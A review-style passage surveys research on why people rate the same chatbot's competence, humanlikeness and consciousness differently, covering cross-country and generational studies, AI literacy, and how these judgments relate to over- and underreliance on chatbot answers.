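# Why people judge the same chatbot's competence so differently, and what those judgments predict

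## What people judge in a chatbot, and when relying on it is a mistake

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which learn patterns from a very large body of writing and use them to produce new text. More than a billion people use chatbots. Psychologists and computer scientists study what users believe about chatbots and what they do with the answers.

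These beliefs vary a great deal. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 in which 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. About 43% chose 1. The rest gave ratings as high as 100, and the overall average was 21.5. The same people also rated ten capacities related to thinking, such as memory, planning and reasoning. Those ratings averaged 59, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically fall from the average) of 25 points. Ratings of humanlikeness also differ between people and between countries. Some of this spread may come from what people had used ChatGPT for, or how little they had used it, but they were all rating the same product.

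The disagreement matters only if it affects what people do. Someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may accept a wrong answer from it, and someone who thinks little of it may reject a right one.

### Competence, warmth, humanlikeness and authority

Perceived competence is how capable a person believes a chatbot to be, in general or on a given question, whatever its real accuracy. Warmth is how friendly and well-meaning it seems. Both concepts come from social psychology research on how people judge each other. Fiske (2006), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, ties warmth to perceived intent (friendliness, sincerity, helpfulness) and competence to perceived ability (intelligence, skill, efficacy). The reasoning is that people who meet a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well and is able to act on those intentions. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards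 them* reviews evidence suggesting that trust among humans depends more on warmth than on competence.

People judge machines on both warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) ran nine studies for *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*. Participants saw AI systems as warmer when the systems pursued interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when the systems operated without human oversight. Operating without oversight is poor evidence that a system is right, so perceived competence can rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *The silicon service spectrum*, a study of chatbots, found that moderately competent models came across as warmest, and that warmth was lower at both extremes of competence.

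Perceived humanlikeness is how much a chatbot seems like a human being. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or personality to something that is not human. Making a chatbot seem more humanlike may not make it seem more competent. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, randomly assigned 2,400 people to different versions of one chatbot. The most humanlike version had a first name, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warm manner. People rated it about 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not differ significantly.

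Perceived authority is how far a person treats the chatbot's answer as settling a question. A user can think a chatbot is very competent without giving it much authority, for example by still looking up what it says. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists stylistic features that reinforce authority, including citations, orderly structure and a confident tone. A language model can produce all of these as fluently for a fabricated fact as for a true one.

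### Attributed intelligence and attributed experience

Beliefs about a chatbot's mind have their own structure. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. A typical survey covered one capacity, so a respondent might judge whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

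The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together into a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation between characters. They named one Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, and the other Agency, which included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of Agency and little Experience, a combination that a single scale from less mind to more mind could not represent. Views on which character deserved punishment for causing a death closely tracked Agency, while reluctance to harm a character tracked Experience.

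Gray and colleagues compared characters using ratings averaged over many respondents, so their results don't show whether people who disagree about one chatbot differ along the same dimensions. The ChatGPT ratings that Colombatto and colleagues gathered suggest that they do. The twenty capacities fell into two groups, which together accounted for about 64% of the variation in the ratings. One group, attributed intelligence, is close to Agency. The other, attributed experience, covers the capacity for states such as happiness, fear or guilt. Most people who credit ChatGPT with a fair amount of intelligence credit it with almost no experience. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, as mentioned above, and 12 for experience.

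### The tendency to anthropomorphize

People may disagree about chatbots partly because some see human traits in nonhuman things more readily than others. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) argued in *Who Sees Human?* that these differences are consistent, and developed the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) to measure them. The HRI Scale Database prints all fifteen items in *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025). Five concern animals ("To what extent do cows have intentions?"), and the other ten concern mountains, the wind, trees, cars, television sets, computers and robots. People answer each on a scale from 0 to 10. In the research reported in *Who Sees Human?*, a person's score predicted how much moral concern they extended to a nonhuman agent, how much responsibility and trust they placed in it, and how much it influenced them.

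The measure has known weaknesses. Some people give high numbers to anything, so researchers often add fifteen control items about ordinary features. One of these, in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour*, is about how lethargic the average camera is. A more serious weakness, according to *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, is that many respondents may find a question about the ocean's consciousness unreasonable, so the scores may miss real differences. Someone who regularly swears at their car can still sincerely answer that cars have no free will. The questionnaire also predates current chatbots, and none of its items is about a program that can hold a conversation.

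This research also considers two other personal traits. General trust in AI is a person's usual readiness to depend on AI systems, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Need for cognition is how much a person seeks and enjoys effortful thinking.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so a tired office worker may paste in an answer she only half believes. A doctor who thinks well of a chatbot may still check its answer because a patient's health is at stake.

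Overreliance is accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In one item from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), a chatbot answered the question of which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. Some participants saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw a wrong one, Asian elephants. Accepting the elephants would be overreliance, and rejecting the dolphins would be underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues use overreliance more broadly, to include delegating a decision that a person should not delegate. This is harder to score because there may be no correct answer to compare with.

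The rates of overreliance and underreliance mean little on their own, because a person can avoid the first error by rejecting every answer or the second by accepting every answer. Experimenters would like to see discrimination, which is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, rather than a change in how many answers people accept overall. A related idea is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the real chance that an answer is correct. A user can have the right level of trust on average and still lack discrimination. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, the user's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

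### Three users of one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of every 100 questions correctly, and three people use it. When one of them rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time.

User A accepts every answer and scores 80%. User B thinks people shouldn't believe everything a machine produces, and rejects 30 answers at random. Of the 70 answers B accepts, 56 are right. B works out the other 30 questions alone and gets 15 right, for a total of 71%. User C can somewhat tell right answers from wrong ones, and accepts 90% of the right ones (72 answers) and 30% of the wrong ones (6 answers). C works out the remaining 22 questions alone and gets 11 right, for a total of 83%.

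| User | What the user accepts | Score when the chatbot is 80% accurate | Score when the chatbot is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every answer | 80% | 95% |
| B | A random 70% of answers | 71% | 81.5% |
| C | 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones | 83% | 92% |

B accepts fewer wrong answers than A (14 against 20) but still does worse, because B doubts answers at random and so also rejects 24 right ones. C's advantage comes almost entirely from telling right answers from wrong ones rather than from caution. C accepts 78 answers, and someone who accepted 78 at random would score only about 73%.

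With a chatbot that is 95% accurate, A now outscores C, because C has only five wrong answers to catch but still rejects a tenth of the 95 right ones. If *p* is the chatbot's accuracy, A scores *p* and C scores 0.6*p* + 0.35, so C does better only when the chatbot is less than 87.5% accurate. Whether high trust is a mistake therefore depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how good the user is. A specialist who gets 90% of the questions right unaided would do worse by accepting every answer from the 80% chatbot. The arithmetic also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for drug doses.

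In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory to measure a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general tendency to accept advice. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice they accept. Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the general tendency is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A negative *c* means the person leans towards accepting advice. User B has a *d′* of zero and a *c* of −0.52, while User C has a *d′* of 1.8 and a *c* of −0.38.

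Real people often look more like B than like C. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the cars. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%. The four groups saw the advice in varying detail and scored between 61.8% and 66.9%. The group shown the least detail accepted 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, while the group shown the most accepted 77% and 65%. The extra detail raised the score because it made people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, and most of what they accepted was right.

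Underreliance was also the larger problem in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, barely better than chance. They would have done better by taking more advice, even without getting better at judging it. Most of these systems were single-task tools rather than chatbots, but underreliance also occurs in question answering. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

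### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence on who relies on chatbots comes as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square, called the variance explained, is the share of people's differences on one measure that goes along with their differences on the other. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robot pets, IDAQ scores correlated at 0.21 with openness to a robot as a companion, which is about 4% of the variance. A correlation this small can be real across hundreds of people and still be nearly useless for predicting how any one of them will react.

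Researchers usually report a log-odds coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone accepts an answer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. A coefficient of zero means no association, and a positive one means higher odds. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the factor that multiplies the odds. Mishra and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.145 for adding written explanations to the advice, which gives a factor of 1.16, or 16% higher odds of a correct decision. The share of correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points, from about 62% to about 65%.

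None of these figures alone shows that a judgment caused an act. In the ChatGPT study, Colombatto and colleagues also gave people advice on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The share of conflicting advice that a person took correlated at 0.58 with how much they trusted ChatGPT on that task, a strong correlation for this field. But people were asked about trust at the end, and they may have reported high trust because they had just taken the advice over forty questions. A third factor may also explain both. For example, a person who knows little about countries' populations has good reason to rate the chatbot's advice highly and to follow it.

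Random assignment removes much of this doubt, since chance alone decides which chatbot each person uses. But the experimenter assigns the chatbot's design, not people's judgments of it. If a friendlier chatbot seems more humanlike and people also accept more of its answers, the friendliness may have caused both, without humanlikeness affecting whether people accept the answers.

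## One chatbot rated by people in ten countries

Between August and October 2024, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries to talk to the same chatbot and then rate it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and was instructed to talk about everyday subjects such as food. Participants talked to it in their own language for four to five minutes. They knew they were talking to a machine, and the instructions kept the chatbot from claiming to have a body or emotions. In a second study, with 2,400 people, the researchers varied how humanlike the chatbot was and tested whether trust changed with it.

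### The ratings and the reasons people gave

Participants in the first study rated the chatbot on ten qualities, each on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as attributing the quality to the chatbot. Almost 68% of participants found it humanlike and 25% found it machinelike. Higher shares rated it intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

Participants emphasized different things when they answered in their own words. The researchers asked whether anything specific had made them feel that they were, or were not, talking to a human. Of the participants, 32.1% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24.4% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, 22.5% how fast it responded and 18.4% how authentic it seemed. Only 8.8% mentioned intelligence and 5.5% empathy. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, or at most five people out of 1,100, although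 about 825 had rated the chatbot as conscious.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers drew up 38 labels and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to apply them to everyone's answers. When two of the researchers labelled the same 100 people's answers, their agreement averaged only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the labels were rare, which lowers this figure. The counts also include complaints, so someone who thought the chatbot replied too fast to be human counts under response speed. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 32.1% versus 0.5%.

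Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that a chatbot seems humanlike because of how it writes and responds, not because people imagine it is sentient. Answers to the open questions can't fully support this, because participants were asked what had caused their impression, and someone who came to see the chatbot as conscious because the conversation flowed well would probably mention the conversation. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) lists eight features of a chatbot's behavior that can lead people to see it as conscious, including fluency, knowledge and empathy. These overlap with what participants described.

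### What a "conscious" rating means

Other surveys have found much less belief in conscious chatbots. In the American survey of ChatGPT mentioned earlier, the average rating for conscious experience was 21.5 out of 100. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of global surveys, reports that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. Agnew, the organization's research director, says more cautiously that one third of people have considered the possibility. The surveys covered different populations, which may explain some of the difference, but they also asked different questions.

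The five-point scale may have led people to interpret "conscious" loosely. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues took their items from earlier research, including the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of scales for judging robots. On one Godspeed item, people rate a machine between "unconscious" and "conscious". A program that replies promptly and sensibly is closer to "conscious" in the everyday sense of being awake and aware. Someone could choose a 4 for that reason without believing that the program feels anything. Words for consciousness also don't match exactly across languages.

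People who understand the word "conscious" in the same way may still mean different things when they say a chatbot is conscious. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes they might have. One is giving the answer a survey seems to expect. Another is imagining that the chatbot is conscious, much as people do with a cartoon character, while believing that it is not. A third is deciding to treat it as conscious in case it is. The others include half-belief, full belief and delusion.

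Peters focuses on whether people use the idea in their own reasoning and decisions, and whether they keep it when they meet evidence against it. A researcher could, for example, check whether people feel guilty after insulting the chatbot. A single rating after a short chat about food can't distinguish between these attitudes. The 75% therefore measures how many people choose the word "conscious" when a survey offers it. Far fewer may believe the chatbot is conscious. The 90% who called it intelligent may matter more for reliance, because seeing a chatbot as intelligent is a better predictor of taking its advice than seeing it as conscious.

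### Differences by age and country

Men and women gave similar ratings of humanlikeness, as did light and heavy users of AI. Ratings rose with age until about 48 and then fell. On the fitted curve, a 48-year-old rates the chatbot about half a point higher than a 20-year-old and about 0.3 points higher than a 70-year-old. The peak is uncertain, because rounding in the published figures alone could move it anywhere from about 45 to 53. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines age more closely within the United States.

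The average humanlikeness rating was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap. Sorting ten averages into a high group and a low group produces some difference even if the countries are really identical.

Each country had 100 participants, except the United States, which had 200, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. At those values, sorting the countries this way would produce a gap of about 0.18 points on average even if they didn't differ at all. The actual gap was 0.69, so most of it is probably not due to the sorting. The averages for single countries are much less reliable. For a sample of 100, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point either way, so the order of countries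 within a group means little.

People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. The group a person's country belongs to accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so many Germans must have found the chatbot more humanlike than many Brazilians did.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the gap. In their exploratory analysis, countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to give higher average ratings (r = 0.52). With only ten countries, this correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.127), and its true value could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to very strong. The four countries in the low group are also the four richest, so income explains the split as well as culture does.

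An older theory about culture would have predicted different groups. According to *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, researchers have often argued that Koreans and Japanese anthropomorphize robots more than Germans and Americans do, because of a tradition of seeing spirits in objects. In the ten-country study, all four nationalities were in the low group. There is some evidence for the older theory in a study by Folk, Wu and Heine, which PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes as finding East Asian participants more accepting of social chatbots. But those participants responded to imagined situations and did not talk to a chatbot. Research on anthropomorphism in general fits the ten-country results a little better. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites higher IDAQ scores among adults in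 India and China than in the United States.

General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the groups either. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the two countries are in different groups. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, yet South Korea is in the group that found the chatbot less humanlike.

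### Do people in different countries use rating scales differently?

It is also possible that people in all ten countries see the chatbot in much the same way but fill in questionnaires differently. Some people tend to choose ratings near the top of a scale and others stay near the middle, whatever the question is about. This habit is called response style. If one style is more common in some countries than in others, the average ratings will differ even where opinions are similar.

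Suppose one person rates the chatbot 5 for humanlike, 5 for intelligent and 4 for conscious, and another rates it 4, 4 and 3. The first person may think more highly of the chatbot, or may just prefer higher numbers. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared average ratings, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), a study of how people from different cultures match music to tastes, shows some ways to check. The researchers averaged each person's 36 ratings to find people who prefer high numbers, and calculated the share of those ratings that were a 1 or a 5 to find people who prefer extremes. They then subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings and divided the results by that person's standard deviation. With this correction, the two people above would have identical scores.

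The correction also removes real differences in overall opinion. If Nigerians truly find a chatbot more humanlike, more intelligent and more conscious than Germans do, their corrected scores may look the same as the Germans'. Corrected scores can only show differences in pattern, such as people in one country rating the chatbot as more humanlike than intelligent and people in another doing the reverse.

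Larger international surveys have similar problems. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries on whether they would accept AI as a companion, mental health adviser, doctor or children's teacher. Willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as anxiety and trust in online information. But people answered by agreeing or disagreeing with four statements, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor." All four were worded in favor of using AI, so a person who tends to agree with statements would seem more willing to use it.

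Translation also makes it harder to compare countries. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, notes that its checks do not establish that the questions work the same way in every language. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) reports that formal tests on some political attitudes have repeatedly shown that scores are not fully comparable between countries. For its least reliable measure, the paper recommends using the scores only to rank countries, not to measure how far apart they are.

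Some evidence suggests that translation does not fully explain the differences in ratings. Nigerians and Americans both took part in English, but Nigeria was in the high group and the United States in the low one. Their conversations may have differed, however, because participants could steer the chatbot towards their own interests.

A later experiment removed that problem by having people read conversations instead of holding them. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each of 3,646 English-speaking adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria then rated ten of them, chosen at random. Nigerians still rated the chatbots as more humanlike than Americans did, and also as more likable and trustworthy. Response style would produce the same pattern of higher ratings on every measure.

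*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* offers some evidence that response style is not the full explanation. Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more humanlike than American participants did, but the two groups' competence ratings did not differ significantly. A general tendency to give high ratings should have raised all three. However, the robot study compared only two countries, and the ten-country study included neither China nor a robot. Response style may well account for some of the 0.69-point gap, but the averages alone are not enough to tell how much.

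### What happens when the chatbot becomes more humanlike

Comparing people within one country avoids much of this difficulty, because a habit of choosing high numbers raises the ratings of every version of the chatbot. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in their second study, with 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of features separately, creating four versions of the chatbot, each with about 600 users.

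The first set was about design. The humanlike chatbot had a human name, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machinelike one had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent manner. The second set was about sociability. The sociable chatbot was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

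Compared with the plainest version, humanlike design alone raised the humanlikeness rating by 0.204 points, and sociability alone raised it by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386 points, almost exactly the sum, so neither made the other more effective. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

Humanlike behavior can also have the opposite effect. In Anthis and colleagues' conversations, behaviors such as reassuring the user, describing feelings or claiming to have a sister made chatbots seem slightly less humanlike and less trustworthy on average. Claiming a romantic relationship with the user, with endearments such as "my darling", was among the most damaging. The results may differ because participants were reading other people's conversations, where warmth they would enjoy in their own may seem false. Some of the behaviors were also much more extreme than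 an informal tone and a first name.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust partly with a game. Each participant received 100 points, worth a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot could then return any share of it. Someone who sent 60 points would keep 40, and the chatbot would receive 180. The participant would finish with 130 points if the chatbot returned half, but only 40 if it returned nothing.

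People sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots (p = 0.97). Because a small or noisy study can produce a high p-value even when there is an effect, the researchers ran a further test, which ruled out differences larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either. But people sent more messages to the most humanlike version, so the changes were strong enough to affect other behavior.

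The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because people did not think the humanlike chatbot was more competent or more likely to share their goals. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because none of the four versions changed how competent the chatbot seemed. Another possible explanation is that the game's instructions told participants the AI was trying to maximize its own points, which gave them a good reason not to expect generosity from it, however friendly it had been.

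The game also measures a different kind of trust from trust in a chatbot's answers. A user might believe what a chatbot says about headaches and still doubt that it would return any money. The researchers asked in a questionnaire whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, but they did not test whether people would accept wrong answers, so the results don't show whether a humanlike chatbot increases overreliance.

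The setting matters too, because people chatted casually for a few minutes and nothing important depended on what the chatbot told them. Friendly behavior might have more influence on someone who is frightened about a diagnosis or who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year. Both studies also used a text-only interface and a model from August 2024. The ratings may be out of date for newer models, especially because so many people judged the chatbot by its conversational flow and speed, which vary between models.

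### Opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan

The effects may differ between countries in ways the overall results don't show. In Brazil, more humanlike chatbots increased people's self-reported trust, wish to use the chatbot again and sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, the version with the humanlike design but without the added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and so quicker to notice when one seems insincere.

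The researchers describe these country results as exploratory. They planned the second study in advance, but because of an upload problem they did not register the plan before collecting the data. Each version of the chatbot had only about 100 users in each country. They also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual threshold for significance, about five would appear significant by chance even if the design had no effect. Related outcomes can also move together by chance. If the Japanese users of one version happened to be less keen on chatbots, they would probably give lower ratings for trust, friendship and future use.

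The same caution applies to the humanlikeness ratings. The combined changes raised them significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This split may not reflect a cultural difference, because samples of this size would often miss a real effect. If the true increase were 0.386 points in every country, a comparison between two groups of 100 would detect it only about 60% of the time. We would then expect significant results in three or four of the six countries, which is consistent with the three observed.

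Anthis and colleagues had far more participants per country and found no significant differences between countries in how people reacted to the chatbots' companion-like behavior. Their four countries did not include Brazil or Japan, so the opposite reactions there still need to be tested with more participants.

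## Age, knowledge of AI and what people are told about the chatbot

Most disagreement about chatbots is between people in the same country. Researchers have tried to explain it by people's age, how much they know about AI, and how others have described the technology to them.

### Four generations of Americans

The main study of age is *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the American age study mentioned earlier. Its 1,485 participants, aged 18 to 77, used a simulated chatbot. Each clicked a button to send 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and everyone received the same answers.

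The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions that differed only in how the answers were presented. Some participants read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants rated every answer for accuracy and risk, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was and how natural, humanlike, conscious, lifelike and competent it seemed. The researchers added the last five ratings into an anthropomorphism score out of 25.

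The table compares each generation with the average of all four. In the last two columns, a number below 1 means lower odds of giving a high rating.

| Generation | Anthropomorphism score | Odds of a higher trustworthiness rating | Odds of a higher accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (18–26) | 1.14 points lower | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials (27–42) | 0.46 points higher | No clear difference | 1.38 |
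| Gen X (43–57) | No clear difference | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby Boomers (58–77) | 0.47 points higher | No clear difference | 0.80 |

Gen Z stands out on all three measures. As far as the researchers knew, every answer was correct, so Gen Z's doubts were not a reaction to mistakes. The doubts may be a sign of underreliance, but the experiment included no wrong answers, so it could not test whether Gen Z would also have been better at spotting errors.

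Baby Boomers found the system more humanlike than Gen Z did but gave its information low accuracy ratings. Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people may be used to getting information from established institutions, such as newspapers, and may be unsure where a chatbot fits in.

The differences between generations are small compared with the differences within each one. Judging from the published coefficients and standard errors, generation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in anthropomorphism scores. The samples also differed in more than age. About half of the Gen Z participants were Hispanic or Latino, compared with 5% of the Baby Boomers. Gen Z's lower scores for anthropomorphism, trust and accuracy remained after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender. But of the five questions that make up the anthropomorphism score, only the one about consciousness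 still showed a clear difference.

Age had no overall effect on whether people said they would check an answer, but it did affect which answers they said they would check. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about medication and health, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. One possible reason is that older people take more medicines and so have more to lose from a mistake. Participants only stated their intentions and did not have to look anything up.

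It is not clear why Gen Z was more skeptical. The researchers suggest that young adults have used AI more and heard more about its errors, but they did not measure anyone's experience with AI. A survey taken at one time also can't separate the effect of being 22 from the effect of having grown up with the internet. Gen Z's ratings should rise as its members get older if their age matters, but may stay low if growing up with the internet does. The ten-country study also found lower humanlikeness ratings among young adults, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to this simulated chatbot.

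People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The researchers read 400 answers about whether the system was like a real person. One Gen Z participant said yes because the information was accurate and came with statistics, while another said no because the answers were so exact. People with low anthropomorphism scores more often appealed to a fixed belief, such as that a machine can never be like a person, which a conversation is unlikely to change.

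### A voice and the word "I"

The generational comparison reuses data from *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), the same team's earlier analysis of all 2,165 participants. The two papers' findings on the effects of the voice and the word "I" are consistent, but because the papers share participants, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

Hearing the voice raised anthropomorphism scores by about 0.7 points out of 25 in the full sample and made the answers seem more accurate. In the generational analysis, the voice had much the same effect at every age. It read out the same words that appeared on the screen, so it gave people no more reason to believe them.

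The word "I" had no overall effect, but in the full sample it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" makes the chatbot sound like an expert on medication but like someone offering an opinion on careers. Participants may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times.

Each additional point on the anthropomorphism score was associated with 30% higher odds of a better trust rating. This does not show that seeming humanlike makes people trust a chatbot, because one of the five questions in the score is about competence, and people have reason to trust a system they consider competent. The voice raised the anthropomorphism score without significantly raising overall trustworthiness, but it raised the score so little that the experiment could easily have missed a resulting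 effect on trust.

### Do people who know less about AI want it more?

AI literacy is what a person knows about AI, such as how it works, where companies use it and what it gets wrong. In an online sample of 301 people, 64% expected those who know more about AI to be keener on using it. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

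*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, contrary to the predictions it reports. The researchers tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. Students who scored lower were more willing to have a chatbot help with their essays and poems. In another sample, people who scored lower reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, low scorers were more willing to use an AI rather than a human for tasks such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story.

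Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and writing a news article. People with lower AI literacy were more interested in AI, even though they rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. The link between low literacy and interest in AI became stronger when the researchers took perceived capability and fear into account.

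The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and reported more awe. Someone who knows that a program predicts which jokes people will laugh at by matching patterns may be less impressed than someone who imagines it has a sense of humor. People who judge a chatbot less competent can therefore be more eager to use it.

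The link between AI literacy and willingness to use AI also depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 members of a consumer panel considered either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, or tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking facts and sources for the outlet. People with lower literacy were again more willing to use AI for the first kind of task, but people with *higher* literacy were more willing to use it for the second. Asking a chatbot for a fact is more like the second kind, so these results give little reason to think that people who know less about AI are the most likely to accept its factual answers.

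The link also varied widely in strength. Literacy accounts for about 10% of the variation in willingness in the representative sample, but only about 0.5% in the sample of 1,000 that rated capability. Careless answering may also explain part of the results. A person who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and tend to land near the middle of every rating scale. If attentive people mostly prefer a human for creative tasks, careless participants will look both less literate and more open to AI. In most samples, the researchers removed people who failed simple attention questions. They also found that the link with past use held after they accounted for general knowledge scores, which should also be low for careless participants. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain everything.

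None of the studies taught anyone about AI, so they don't show that a course would reduce people's interest in it. In one of them, AI literacy scores were practically unrelated to age among 401 people (r = 0.06), which doesn't support the idea that young adults are more skeptical because they know more about AI.

### Overestimating what one achieves with ChatGPT

Other research suggests that people who know more about AI have a different problem. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions of the kind used in the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. On average, they answered about 13 correctly, around three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they believed they had answered 16.5 correctly.

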